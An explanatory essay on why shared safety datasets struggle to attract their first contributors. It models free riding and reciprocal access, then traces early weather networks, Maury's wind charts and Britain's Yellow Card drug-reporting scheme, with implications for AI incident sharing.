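# The cold start problem in safety data: how shared safety datasets got their first contributors, and what that means for AI

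## Why does a shared safety dataset start empty and stay empty?

A shared safety dataset collects records of harm and near misses from many people or organisations so that others can learn from them. Doctors report suspected side effects to drug regulators, pilots report close calls, security researchers list software flaws, and several groups now collect cases in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems failed. These fields pool records for much the same reason, to reveal patterns that a single contributor could miss. A hospital that sees one patient's liver fail after a new drug will probably put it down to chance, but someone who can read the records of two hundred hospitals may find nine such patients.

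Many of these collections have trouble getting started. The *cold start problem* is that a shared dataset attracts no *contributors* (people or organisations that supply records) while it is empty, so it stays empty. If enough contributors join, the dataset may reach *critical mass*, the level of participation above which it keeps growing without special effort by its founders.

In the safety professions, an *incident* is an event in which a product or system caused harm or a breach of security, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Records from different contributors are hard to compare unless they follow a *schema*, an agreed format that fixes which fields a record contains and what they mean. For AI, *logs* and *evaluations* matter as well as incident reports. A log is a record of the requests a model received, the answers it gave and the actions it took.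 An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets people compare models.

Much of the data that a shared safety dataset needs already exists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, points out that responsible AI developers and the companies that deploy their models have detailed logs of their own systems' failures. But each company's data is narrow because the logs stay inside the company that made them. So getting companies to share their records is harder than producing them.

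### Chickens, eggs and free riders

Two obstacles stand in the way, and discussions of data sharing often run them together.

One reason is the chicken-and-egg problem: buyers and sellers each avoid a marketplace that the other group hasn't joined. Caillaud and Jullien's *Chicken and egg* models competition between online intermediaries that face this problem. It arises from what economists call an indirect network externality, where a service is worth more to one group of users when another group uses it too. A safety dataset has readers instead of buyers and contributors instead of sellers. The same firm is often both, but the problem remains because an empty dataset gives a firm nothing to read and so no reason to take part.

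The other obstacle is free riding. Anyone can read a full, open dataset without contributing to it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models this problem with two firms that each spend money on computer security. Each firm shares some fraction of what it learns, and that fraction of its spending also protects the other firm. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of this shared spending protects a firm as well as a dollar it spends itself.

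Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on their own, and each agrees to share half. Both can then cut their spending to 6.67 and stay as safe as before, because half of the other firm's 6.67 supplies the missing 3.33. If firm A stops sharing while firm B continues, B receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. A receives half of that and needs to spend only 5. Breaking the agreement therefore saves A 1.67, and B no longer gets anything in return for sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when firms choose for themselves, both share nothing, even though full sharing would lower their total costs.

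In this model, sharing costs nothing and carries no legal risk, and neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach. A firm still withholds information, but only because its partner, once helped, would spend less on security and so have less to share. Real firms have the other reasons to withhold it too.

The evidence from the time is thin but consistent with this explanation. In 1998 a US presidential directive authorised Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), non-profit bodies through which firms in the same industry share information about cyberattacks. In a 2002 survey cited by Gordon and colleagues, about 48% of companies said they notify no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% named an ISAC. More than a decade later, *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) found that firms were still reluctant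 to share. It quoted the ISACs' own council, which told government auditors that the benefits of sharing are hard to discern while the risks and costs are "direct and foreseeable". *Share and benefit* (Reittinger, Grill and Pernul, 2026) describes the sharing of threat information between organisations as still limited, and the design of incentives for it as underexplored.

### A model of one firm's decision

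A small model shows how the two obstacles differ. A firm has had an incident and is deciding whether to report it to a shared dataset. Reporting costs the firm *c*, which covers the labour of writing the report and the legal exposure it creates. Reporting also brings a *private return*, *r*, which is what the firm gains from its own report, such as help with a fix, public credit or a lower insurance premium. It excludes anything the firm learns from other people's reports. There are *n* other contributors, and each one's data is worth *v* to a reader.

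Suppose first that the dataset is open. A firm that only reads gets *vn*, and a firm that also reports gets *vn* + *r* − *c*, so a firm reports only if *r* exceeds *c*. For example, take *c* = 10, *r* = 2 and *v* = 0.5. With 39 other firms in the dataset, a firm that reports still comes out ahead, with 19.5 + 2 − 10 = 11.5, but it would get 19.5 by only reading. That gap of 8 stays the same however large the dataset grows, so a founder can't rely on growth to solve a free-riding problem.

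Now suppose the founder imposes *reciprocal access*, a rule that only those who contribute may read the pooled data. A firm that stays out gets nothing. It therefore reports if *vn* + *r* exceeds *c*, and the tipping point is

*n* = (*c* − *r*) / *v* = (10 − 2) / 0.5 = 16.

The firm breaks even when 16 others contribute and joins when more than 16 do. Free riding no longer occurs, but the chicken-and-egg problem remains, because each firm joins only if enough others do. Among forty identical firms, the only stable outcomes are that all of them report or none do, and a new dataset starts with none reporting.

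A founder could pay firms to join until the dataset reaches its tipping point. If firms decide one at a time, based only on what the dataset already holds, the first needs a payment of 8 to break even, the second 7.5, and so on, down to 0.5 for the sixteenth. These payments total 68. The table shows the tipping point and total payment under different assumptions, all with reciprocal access.

| Change | *c* | *r* | *v* | Tipping point | Founder's bill |
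|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 | 68 |
| Starting data worth 10 contributors | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Private return raised to 8 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost cut to 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Each contribution worth twice as much | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 36 |
| Starting data worth 10, private return 6 | 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Two modest measures together can persuade the first firm to contribute when neither would alone. In the last row, that firm already finds data worth 5 and gets a private return of 6, for a total of 11 against a cost of 10, so it contributes without further persuasion. The row in which each contribution doubles in value might describe a good schema, since records are worth more when a reader can compare them than when they come in forty formats.

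### Five ways to start

The model leaves a founder five things to try.

*Seeding* means filling a new dataset from existing sources, such as news stories or court files, before asking anyone for new reports. In the example, seed data as valuable as 10 contributors lowers the tipping point from 16 to 6, though it may take a great many old news clippings to match that value. The seed lowers the tipping point only if non-contributors cannot read it. In an open dataset, anyone can read the seed without contributing, so the condition for reporting remains *r* > *c*. Open seeding can still help indirectly, by making the dataset well known enough that people want a place in it, which raises the private return from contributing.

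A founder can also reduce the work and legal risk of reporting. Short forms and automatic uploads remove much of the work, but legal risk is harder to reduce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists antitrust concerns, liability and contractual constraints among the barriers to sharing AI incidents, and suggests safe-harbour frameworks for firms that share in good faith. American pilots who report to NASA get a limited immunity of this kind. Another option is to have the reports held by a *neutral intermediary*, a body that neither regulates nor competes with the contributors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls anonymising and aggregating AI incident data an "eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be right for a chatbot that thousands of companies use, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a reader could often guess which one an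 anonymous report came from.

A firm's decision to share depends on what it believes *c* to be. The US Department of Justice said it would not treat generally accepted cybersecurity sharing as anticompetitive, yet the Congressional Research Service found that some experts and industry participants still worried about information being held back. Firms also fear for their share price, though the evidence on this is mixed. Gordon and colleagues cite work that found significant falls in market value after some breaches. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the retailer Target's shares rose 19% in the three months after news broke of a very large theft of card data, while those of its competitor Costco rose 9% and those of Best Buy fell 22%. One company's share price over three months is weak evidence, but it suggests that a firm can overestimate the cost of disclosure.

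Raising the private return, *r*, has the same effect as cutting the cost, *c*, because only the difference between them enters the formula. Unlike seeding, it also works in open datasets. A researcher who gets a flaw onto the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, earns a credit that others can cite, whether or not anyone else contributes. Once *r* exceeds *c*, the dataset no longer has to reach a tipping point.

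Restricting access to contributors is common, and it turns a free-riding problem into a chicken-and-egg problem. Chicago Booth's *Love It or Hate It?* describes how Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, lets a visitor see three items and then asks for a review or a salary figure. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of competing security companies, is stricter. Palo Alto Networks, a member, writes in *We Can't Do It Alone* that the alliance allows neither free riders nor companies that would rather pay than share. *AI Security Priorities* raises a similar idea for AI, tying reporting requirements to the benefits of membership. But restricting access also shuts out people who have a strong claim to know and nothing to contribute, such as patients, journalists and academic researchers. Excluding them can defeat much of the purpose of safety data, though it hardly matters for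 a credit file.

The last option is to compel firms to report. A law that fines them for not reporting changes the open-access condition to *r* + expected fine > *c*, so in the example the expected fine has to exceed 8. If the regulator discovers only one unreported incident in ten, the fine itself has to exceed 80. Gordon and colleagues propose a subtler form of pressure, in which the sharing body charges each member for the losses that the other members actually suffer and pays back a fixed sum equal to the losses expected under full sharing. Every firm then has a reason to protect the others, and on average the charges and rebates cancel. However, the sharing body must be able to verify each member's losses, and firms that will not report incidents seem unlikely to welcome an audit of those losses.

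### Where the first contributors come from

The model so far treats all firms as identical, which makes the start look harder than it is. Sociologists have studied the same question in strikes, boycotts and neighbourhood campaigns. *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) uses "critical mass" to mean the small part of a population that makes big contributions while most members do little or nothing. In its example, a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes is about to lose its school. Each home would lose $20,000 in value, and a lawyer who could certainly save the school costs $100,000. The neighbourhood would lose $20 million in total, but no single homeowner gains by paying the lawyer, and possibly nobody pays anything. If one property developer owns 50 of the homes, the developer stands to lose $1 million and is $900,000 better off paying the whole fee alone.

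Both neighbourhoods have the same average stake, so the average is a poor guide to whether anything will happen. The same is true of reporting. With *c* = 10, *v* = 0.5 and reciprocal access as before, consider forty firms with an average private return of 5. If they are identical, each waits for ten others and nobody reports. Now suppose five firms have a private return of 11, ten have 8 and twenty-five have 2.6, which also averages 5. The first five report at once because their private return *r* exceeds *c*. The next ten need more than four others to have reported, and five have. The remaining twenty-five need more than 14.8, and fifteen have now reported, so all forty firms end up in the dataset. But if two of the first five hold back, reporting stops at three firms.

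For Centola (2013), the problem with this theory is explaining where the critical mass comes from, since nobody has an obvious incentive to take part before the bandwagon starts. Marwell and Oliver's answer was that resources are unequal, which has an implication for group size. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) dispute the common belief that large groups are worse at collective action. If the cost of a shared good rises with the number of people who share it, large groups do act less often. If the cost hardly varies, large groups should act more, because they are likelier to contain a few members with great interest and resources. Safety datasets should mostly belong to the second case, because a report takes its author about the same work whether ten people read it or ten thousand. The exception is legal exposure, which may well grow with the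 number of readers.

The best documented test of these ideas comes from lending. PayNet, founded in 2001, is a US credit bureau for small-business equipment loans. A lender that joins must share all its past, present and future credit files, and lenders that don't join get nothing. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) traced 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014. Only 23 joined in the first two years, and they shared their files without knowing what they would get back. They were mostly large lenders, spread over many regions, that relied on statistical credit models and so had a use for more data. They also had less to lose, because their existing customers already switched lenders fairly often, whereas customers in the markets they hoped to enter rarely did. Wells Fargo said at the time that the bureau would work "so long as the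 companies contributing information are significant".

As membership grew, lenders outside the bureau lost borrowers and market share to members, which pushed them to join. The model above sets the payoff from staying out at zero, but here it was a loss that grew with *n*. If each new member reduces an outsider's payoff by 0.5, the tipping point in the example falls from 16 to 8. Safety data may not create this pressure to join. A bank that can see a stranger's repayment history wins that customer, but an airline or AI company does not obviously take business from its rivals by reading about their near misses. The study also could not observe lenders that never joined PayNet. PayNet itself is a bureau that survived, and those that stayed empty left no files to analyse.

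Differences between firms also appear in security sharing. The Congressional Research Service reports that New York State found 60% of large banking organisations but only 25% of small ones belonged to the financial industry's ISAC, even though it offers a free tier as well as one that costs $49,950 a year. Perhaps the small banks lacked staff who could use the information, in which case *v* was low for them and a cheaper subscription would not have helped.

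### Quality and trust

The model includes the number of contributors but not what they contribute. This is a weakness under reciprocal access, because a rational member submits whatever report takes the least effort and still qualifies for access. PayNet addresses this by drawing data directly from lenders' internal systems, auditing it, and expelling members that misreport. The Cyber Threat Alliance scores submissions. According to Computerworld, an item new to the system earned five points, each piece of context around it earned ten more, and members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. A company could meet that with 400 new items, each with two pieces of context. The scoring sensibly rewards novelty and detail, but 400 trivial new items would presumably score as well as 400 important ones.

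Who contributes also affects the quality of the data. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews*, a study of Glassdoor data, found that voluntary reviews have a different distribution from reviews written in return for something. People with extreme opinions are more eager to volunteer them. A safety dataset that relies on volunteers may likewise collect spectacular failures and miss ordinary ones. A rule that brings in reluctant contributors can reduce this bias as well as enlarge the dataset.

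Trust is harder to model. A firm deciding whether to report has to guess how the dataset's keeper will behave in five years, perhaps after a lawsuit or a change of management. The model doesn't include shocks such as a leak, which could raise *c* for every contributor at once and push a dataset from well above its tipping point to below it.

### How many cases are enough

A dataset that has passed the tipping point can still be too small to be informative. Suppose a product causes a certain harm once in every 10,000 uses. The chance of seeing no cases in *N* uses is (1 − 1/10,000)^*N*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that figure has to fall to 5%, which takes about 30,000 uses. Doctors have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) states that if a complication has not occurred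 in *N* operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/*N*. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can therefore rule out only a risk above 1% at that level of confidence. *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* gives 30,000 to 50,000 patients without an event as the number needed to exclude a risk of one in 10,000 with 95% to 99% confidence.

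All this assumes that every case reaches the dataset. *Under-reporting* is the share of real events that never do. If only 5% of cases are reported, a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses appears in the records once in 200,000, and the number of uses needed rises from 30,000 to about 600,000. A 5% reporting rate is realistic for medicines. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed published estimates of how many drug reactions go unreported. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites its median across 37 studies as 94%, and 95% for serious reactions. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, which puts the number of uses needed between about 170,000 and 1.5 million.

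One case is seldom enough to convince anybody, either. If it takes three cases before someone notices a pattern, the first 10,000 fully reported uses give only an 8% chance of noticing it. The next 10,000 add 24 percentage points, and reaching 95% takes about 63,000 uses in total. Oliver and colleagues call a curve that starts this way accelerating, and illustrate it with residents of a poor district who telephone city hall about a pothole. Twenty calls bring the chance of a repair to 1%, forty to 10% and sixty to 90%. Early contributors see almost no result, so Oliver and colleagues think contracts or conventions suit such efforts best. Reciprocal access is one such contract. Because the participation model keeps *v* constant, it overstates the value of the first few contributions of data on rare harms.

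Calculating a rate from reported cases also requires the *denominator*, the total number of uses or exposures, which voluntary reporting systems usually do not supply. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance on drug safety advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The guidance instead recommends applying the rule of three to the number of patients in the trials.

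The tipping point and the statistical minimum can differ widely. Suppose each contributor's records cover 2,000 uses of the product. Sixteen contributors, the tipping point in the example, then cover 32,000 uses. If they report every case, they have a 96% chance of catching at least one case of the one-in-10,000 harm. If they report 5% of their cases, the chance falls to 15%, and raising it to 95% would take about 300 contributors.

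## How did early weather networks get observers to send readings?

Meteorologists need readings from many places to see how storms travel, or which winds prevail over an ocean in March. They faced the cold start problem several times between 1780 and 1873, and good accounts survive of what they offered their observers.

### Free instruments from Mannheim

In 1779 the German state of Baden planned a network of 16 weather stations, but it failed. *The early meteorological network of the Societas Meteorologica Palatina (1781–1792)* (Winkler, 2023) attributes the failure to delays in making the instruments. The neighbouring Palatinate learned from this. Its ruler, Karl Theodor, signed the charter of a meteorological society at Mannheim in September 1780 and paid for the instruments himself. The society's secretary, Johann Jakob Hemmer, a court chaplain and physicist, brought Baden's slow glassblower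 to Mannheim and supervised his work.

Each station received a free barometer, two thermometers and a hygrometer (a humidity gauge made from a goose quill). Hemmer sent the barometers and thermometers in duplicate because so many broke on the road. Observers were to read the instruments at 7 a.m., 2 p.m. and 9 p.m. local time, fill in printed tables and return them every six months. In exchange, they became external members of the Mannheim academy, and the court calendar printed their names. The free instruments and the membership gave observers some reason to join even if nobody else did. A few joined mainly for the equipment. The Göttingen physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg agreed to observe partly because he needed a hygrometer for his lectures, then complained that the instruments hadn't come and suggested a colleague for the job.

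Even on these terms, many stations never sent readings. The society invited 57, about 20 sent data in the first year, and it eventually printed data from 39, some of which reported for only a few years. Some of the others had received only broken glass. Louis Cotte in Paris got one case out of three, and its contents had been smashed at customs. The other two turned up in 1789 in an office in Champagne. Winkler suggests that London and Vienna may have doubted that the project would succeed.

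Karl Theodor outlived the network, although short histories tend to say that it ended when his patronage did. Hemmer died in May 1790 and nobody replaced him as secretary. The physician who took over the editing refused to handle the correspondence. Money was already short, because the academy had about 1,500 gulden a year left for printing after salaries, and the third volume of data alone cost 1,942. French troops reached the Rhine in 1792 and cut off much of the academy's income. The last volume appeared in 1795, and that November a fire started by Austrian guns destroyed the original tables.

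The design seems to have had a weakness. Every new station added pages to print, which raised the founder's costs, and the academy made no effort to share those costs with the other participants. By then, scientists outside the society were keen to send data, but the network lacked money to print it and someone to answer letters.

The readings also produced useful results too late to motivate the observers. The founders hoped to forecast the weather from the moon's pull on the atmosphere, which proved to be tiny. Alexander von Humboldt used the data in 1817 to draw the first world map of lines of equal temperature. In 1826, more than forty years after the readings were taken, Heinrich Brandes published a pressure map of Europe for Christmas Eve 1783 that showed a storm system.

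### How old logbooks became charts

Matthew Fontaine Maury, a US Navy lieutenant, took charge of the Navy's Depot of Charts and Instruments in 1842. That year the Navy asked merchant captains to send in their records of winds and currents, but the appeal failed. A Royal Society report, which Maury reprinted in *Explanations and Sailing Directions to Accompany the Wind and Current Charts* (1854), found that captains paid the request very little attention for some years. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, no merchant ship replied until 1851, though that date is hard to reconcile with the Royal Society's count of nearly 1,000 captains taking part by 1852.

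So Maury turned to existing records. The Depot held old logbooks from naval voyages, in which officers had entered the ship's position, the wind and anything remarkable. His book *The Physical Geography of the Sea* (1855) also describes sailors ransacking garrets and sea-chests for old journals.

His staff drew the voyages one at a time on a large chart of the North Atlantic. Along each ship's track they marked the current with an arrow and the wind with a symbol like a comet's tail, whose shape and position showed the wind's force and direction. Colour showed the season (black for winter, green for spring, red for summer, blue for autumn), and a solid, broken or dotted line showed the month within it. Where ships from different years had crossed the same water in the same month, a captain could see how the wind usually blew there.

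The sheets, which the Depot completed in 1847, also showed where no ships went. Ships from New York to Rio de Janeiro sailed most of the way to Africa before turning back towards Brazil. Maury traced this detour to the habits of early European navigators and to tales of a deadly current off Cape São Roque, which turned out to be very weak. The charts showed enough wind for a much straighter course. Later, Maury's office tabulated the winds for each month in five-degree squares. Maury could work out the quickest path from one square to the next because he knew how fast a ship sails at each angle to the wind.

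This method worked with few contributors because one log held months of readings, and a reading from 1830 was as useful as a new one for calculating average winds. But the old logs limited what Maury could offer at first. Most came from voyages to South America or the Mediterranean, while American merchants cared more about northern Europe and China.

A Baltimore captain named Jackson tried the new route with a cargo of flour and reached Rio in February 1848, 38 days after leaving Virginia. The usual passage took about 55 days. Jackson came home in 37 days, which made it less likely that the first voyage was luck, and any other captain could test the route by sailing it once.

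### Charts in exchange for logs

Maury now gave his charts and sailing directions free to captains who agreed to keep an "abstract log", a short record of weather and position on a printed form. *Abstract Log* (Stein, 1992) describes the receipt that each captain signed. NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, quotes a warning printed on some forms: "Vessels that fail to return abstracts will forfeit their claims to the charts."

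This is reciprocal access. Such schemes usually have little to offer their first contributors, but here the old logs had already supplied enough data for a useful chart. The first captain to sign received that chart whether or not anyone else joined. If he didn't report, he risked losing access to the next, better edition.

The charts were worth a good deal of money to shipowners. A merchants' magazine that Maury quotes assumed a freight rate of 15 cents per ton per day and a saving of 15 days on long voyages. At that rate, a ship carrying 1,000 tons would gain $2,250 on one outward trip. Maury also reports that the average passage to California fell from 183 days to 135, though some of that drop came from the fast clipper ships built during the gold rush.

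Some ships lacked the instruments for Maury's observations, although he claimed that the observations cost "nothing additional" because a well-run ship already carried the instruments and needed the readings to navigate. A captain returning to Norfolk from the West Indies in 1852 apologised that very few vessels from his port had a barometer or thermometer. He sent in his wind directions anyway, because he had signed the contract. Maury's *Explanations and Sailing Directions*, in the 1858 edition, allows for such ships by requiring only a simple log from merchant captains in exchange for the charts. It invites those who are willing to fill in the much longer naval version.

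The contrast between 1842 and 1848 is about as close as this history comes to an experiment. The Navy asked captains for much the same work both times, but it had a chart to show them only in 1848. The gold rush complicates the comparison a little because it gave captains a new reason to want speed. But Jackson reached Rio before the rush began, and the Royal Society credited the charts with winning captains over.

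### Why the nations agreed about the sea first

In November 1851 the British government asked the United States to join a uniform plan for weather observations on land. In reply, Maury proposed a single system for all countries that would cover both land and sea. Russia, Austria, Bavaria and Belgium already had their own systems on land and were reluctant to change them, and the Royal Society saw no "practical advantage" in pressing for uniformity. Maury advised his government to drop the land part for the time being.

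Captains and countries had less to give up at sea, because they had mostly kept logs however they liked. Twelve delegates from ten nations met in Brussels from 23 August to 8 September 1853, according to Google Arts & Culture, and agreed on a common log. It specified the columns, the hours and the method for each reading, including the use of a wooden bucket to haul up seawater. Braun (2000), in *Scientific vision, a passion for observation, and the impetus for change*, finds that logs kept after the conference are strikingly alike and that this made the charts more accurate.

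Even with an agreed format, observers still faced awkward choices. A French naval officer translating the instructions asked Maury what to enter after four hours of wind from the north-north-west and four from the south-south-west. Maury told him to write eight hours from the west, although the wind had not blown from that direction, and to explain the entry in the remarks column.

The exchange ended in 1861, when Maury left to join the Confederate Navy. The charts stopped appearing, and American ships stopped keeping the logs. Even with a thousand contributors, the scheme still depended on the office that turned their logs into charts. The records survived, and in the 1990s American and Chinese scientists digitised about 1.4 million of the ships' observations.

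### From a record to a warning

Joseph Henry, the first secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, wanted readings from across the United States to solve what he called "the problem of American storms". WeatherNation's *Thomas Jefferson and the Telegraph* describes a circular in the press that recruited volunteers, more than 100 of whom were reporting regularly by the end of 1849. Smithsonian Magazine (2017) reports that the network had about 150 observers early on and about 600 later. They received instructions, and Henry proposed to give barometers and thermometers to the most important stations. Observers got little in return for regular work, but the network needed only a few hundred people who liked watching the weather, in a country of more than 20 million. Oliver and Marwell describe this advantage of large groups.

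Henry also asked for help from people with no special interest in weather. By 1849 he had persuaded several telegraph companies to carry weather reports free, as History of Information's *Joseph Henry Organizes Sending Weather Information by Telegraph* recounts. Operators were to pause morning traffic and send a brief description of local conditions, according to Bunk, a history website. This took a few minutes of line time and required no new staff. Within a few years, visitors to the Smithsonian could see the day's weather across the country on a map in the lobby.

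American storms generally move from west to east, and Henry had seen in 1847 that the telegraph could therefore warn eastern towns before a storm reached them. Suppose a gale moving at 30 miles an hour has just struck a town 300 miles west of a port. A letter travelling at the same speed would arrive with the gale, so the barometer reading in it would be useful only for later study. A telegram would deliver that reading within minutes and give the port nearly ten hours to prepare.

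Maury could start with old logs because a reading for a chart keeps its value for decades. A reading for a storm warning is worth almost nothing by the next day, so a warning service can't be filled in advance from an archive. Its contributors also benefit unequally. The western town sends the valuable reading and gets no warning from the towns to its east, while the eastern port gains the most and has the least to give back. The participation model doesn't account for this, because it treats each contributor's data as worth the same to every reader. This kind of network needs somebody to pay for the western stations on behalf of the eastern ones.

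In Britain, the government got observers to send readings after a disaster. Robert FitzRoy had run the Meteorological Department of the Board of Trade since 1854. According to The Independent, the department began as a depot for wind charts to help British captains plan their routes. Aberystwyth University's *Royal Charter storm of 1859* (2023) reports that FitzRoy had been lobbying for storm warnings since the summer of 1859. On the night of 25 October, a storm wrecked 133 ships and killed more than 800 people, according to Country Life's *Curious Questions*. The steam clipper *Royal Charter* was among the ships lost, and only 41 of the roughly 500 people aboard survived.

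FitzRoy charted the storm from readings taken as it passed and showed that forecasters could have seen it coming. His analysis helped win approval in December for a warning service, which would need current readings. Weather reports began to reach London by telegraph on 1 September 1860, and the Met Office dates the first storm warning to 5 February 1861. According to the University of Melbourne, 24 stations sent reports. In return, the coast received warnings, shown as patterns of cones and drums on a staff that any crew could see, even if it had not supplied a reading. FitzRoy called the work "a race to warn the outpost before the gale reaches them". Sailors on the Tyne ignored the first signal and many drowned, after which crews took the warnings seriously.

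### One hour for everybody

Storms cross borders, so a national warning service soon needs its neighbours' readings. To map a storm, observers have to take their readings at the same moment, and the old rules about hours made this difficult. The Mannheim observers read their instruments by local time, which suits the study of climate because every station reports the same part of its own day. But seven o'clock in Moscow comes about two hours before seven o'clock in Mannheim, and a gale moving at 30 miles an hour travels 60 miles in that time.

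Meteorologists met at Leipzig in August 1872 to prepare for a full congress. The questions sent out with the invitations covered observation periods and data exchange, according to *150 Years The Leipzig Meteorological Conference 1872*. The congress met in Vienna from 2 to 16 September 1873. According to *The First International Polar Year*, its most important discussions were about standard methods, common units, a single set of symbols and the exchange of results. The congress also adopted an American scheme for simultaneous observations around the world. In practice, the Scottish Meteorological Society and the US government would swap readings that each was already collecting, as Buchan explained in *Simultaneous Meteorological Observations*, published in *Nature* in 1874.

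National services had refused this kind of uniformity on land twenty years earlier. They probably accepted it later partly because the telegraph had made a neighbouring country's readings useful the same day. By then, even the successful agreement on observations at sea needed revising. Scott, in *Conference for Maritime Meteorology*, reported that the Vienna congress had called for a new meeting to reconsider the decisions made in Brussels.

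### Readings that blame nobody

Early weather networks had a major advantage over safety datasets because the captains and monks who sent readings could not be held responsible for the weather they recorded. Contributing took only an instrument and a few minutes' work, so a founder could donate the instrument or fit the work into an existing routine. Maury's form asked for the names of the ship and its captain, and nobody seems to have minded. A hospital reporting a death that it may have caused worries mainly about being held responsible, and giving it a free form does not address that.

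A few of Maury's contributors took a risk by sharing their records. He asked whaling captains to record where they found whales, and published charts of the whaling grounds. These charts must have helped the captains' rivals. Warships that shared their logs revealed their movements. Maury wrote that if an enemy captured a ship in wartime, its abstract log was "to be held sacred", so that the observations could continue. This covered only the log, not the ship, but it is the closest these cases come to legal protection for a contributor.

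Fixed hours also meant that observers never had to decide whether an event deserved a report, because they recorded the weather at two o'clock whether it was clear or stormy. The readings from calm days supply the denominator for calculating how often storms occur. Hemmer could tell from a blank entry that a reading was missing. By contrast, when a hospital sends no incident reports for a month, the people running the dataset can't tell whether the month was safe or staff didn't report what happened.

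## How did drug safety systems get doctors to report suspected side effects?

A doctor who reports a side effect has often prescribed the drug that may have caused it, so the report could lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. Britain began asking doctors for these reports in 1964 through its Yellow Card scheme, which is still running. Good records survive of what the scheme promised doctors and how many responded.

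Britain's Yellow Card scheme grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that its manufacturer also promoted for morning sickness, and it reached Britain in April 1958 as Distaval. The first cases of babies with malformed limbs came to light in Germany in 1959. The manufacturer denied any link, and the drug stayed on sale in Britain until December 1961. TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004) puts the number of affected babies at about 10,000 worldwide, more than 500 of them in Britain. Few British doctors can have seen more than one or two cases, and no office collected them. In 1963 Kenneth Robinson, who became health minister the following year, told Parliament that the public had been "almost uniquely unprotected".

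In June 1963 the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs under Sir Derrick Dunlop. Bill Inman, the doctor who ran its register of side effects, later recalled that the first cards filled one shoe box. His recollection seems about right, since Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, gives a total of nine cards for 1963.

### A card and a promise

On 4 May 1964, Dunlop wrote to every doctor in the country. He asked them to report without delay "any untoward condition" that might result from drug treatment. Dentists received a similar letter in June.

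Doctors replied on a postage-paid yellow card. They entered the patient's details, the drugs with their doses and dates, the suspected reaction and its outcome. The card sealed for posting, which kept the patient's name private while cards still carried it, until 2000. The card could be short because the committee had doctors around the country who could visit or call the sender. According to Hansard (1980), headquarters staff read each report and passed it to one of these local medical officers if it needed following up.

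Dunlop asked doctors to report suspected side effects without waiting for proof. A family doctor with one sick patient can rarely prove that a drug was responsible, and proof may take years. A suspicion is also easier to put in writing, because the doctor admits less. Some of the reports were wrong, so the committee had to look for patterns across them and could not treat any single report as a finding.

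The letter also promised that the committee and its staff would treat every report in "complete professional confidence", and said that health ministers had undertaken never to use the information for disciplinary purposes or for enquiries about prescribing costs. The promise about costs makes sense because the state paid for the drugs. A card naming an expensive new medicine could have helped an official find out why a doctor's prescriptions cost so much.

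These promises covered what the committee and the ministers would do, but a court might have taken a different view. In March 1964, Lord Taylor asked whether a subpoena could force the committee to produce a doctor's letter, and Lord Newton, replying for the government, did not answer on the spot (Hansard, 1964). Doctors evidently found the promise good enough, and 40 years later the TSO review found no support for changing it.

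Some later evidence suggests that confidentiality affects how much doctors report. In the 1990s, specialists treating HIV rarely reported side effects, partly because they worried about identifying their patients. A special scheme launched in November 1997 used forms that left out identifying details. It brought in 207 reports in its first seven months, compared with 112 in the seven months before. The scheme also had its own newsletter, which may explain some of the increase.

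Doctors received no fee for reporting. A working party in the 1980s reasoned that a large fee would attract trivial reports, while a small one would persuade nobody and cost too much to administer. Doctors did get information from the committee, which occasionally sent out yellow leaflets warning about particular drugs, such as a group of arthritis medicines in August 1965. The leaflets also showed doctors that someone was reading their reports.

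The leaflets went to every doctor, including those who had never sent a card, so doctors could free ride on others' reports. Doctors who reported gained little personally, perhaps only the satisfaction of doing their duty with thalidomide still fresh in their memory. Dunlop's design worked mainly by keeping the effort of reporting even smaller than that benefit.

### How many cards came back

By official counts, the committee received 1,073 yellow cards in 1964 and about 700 a month in the busiest year of the 1970s. The TSO review mentions up to 100 cards a week in the first year, which must describe the best weeks. Inman remembered the flow growing to a thousand cards a month or more. He may have been thinking of a later period or a wider count, since reports from all sources, including drug companies, passed a thousand a month in 1981, according to Hansard (1990).

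The table sets some of the yearly counts beside the reminders that the government listed in Hansard (1980).

| Year | Yellow cards | Reminders to doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1,073 | Dunlop's letter |
| 1965 | 3,425 | A letter and a note in a warning leaflet |
| 1966 | 1,936 | None |
| 1971 | 2,218 | None |
| 1972 | 3,087 | A letter |
| 1975 | 3,275 | None |
| 1976 | 4,929 | A note in every prescription pad from July |
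| 1977 | 8,424 | The same note, for a full year |

Reports fell by 43% in 1966 and then averaged about 2,800 a year for a decade. The scheme survived without reaching critical mass. A doctor's reasons for sending a card hardly depended on how many other doctors sent one, so participation by some doctors did little to draw in others.

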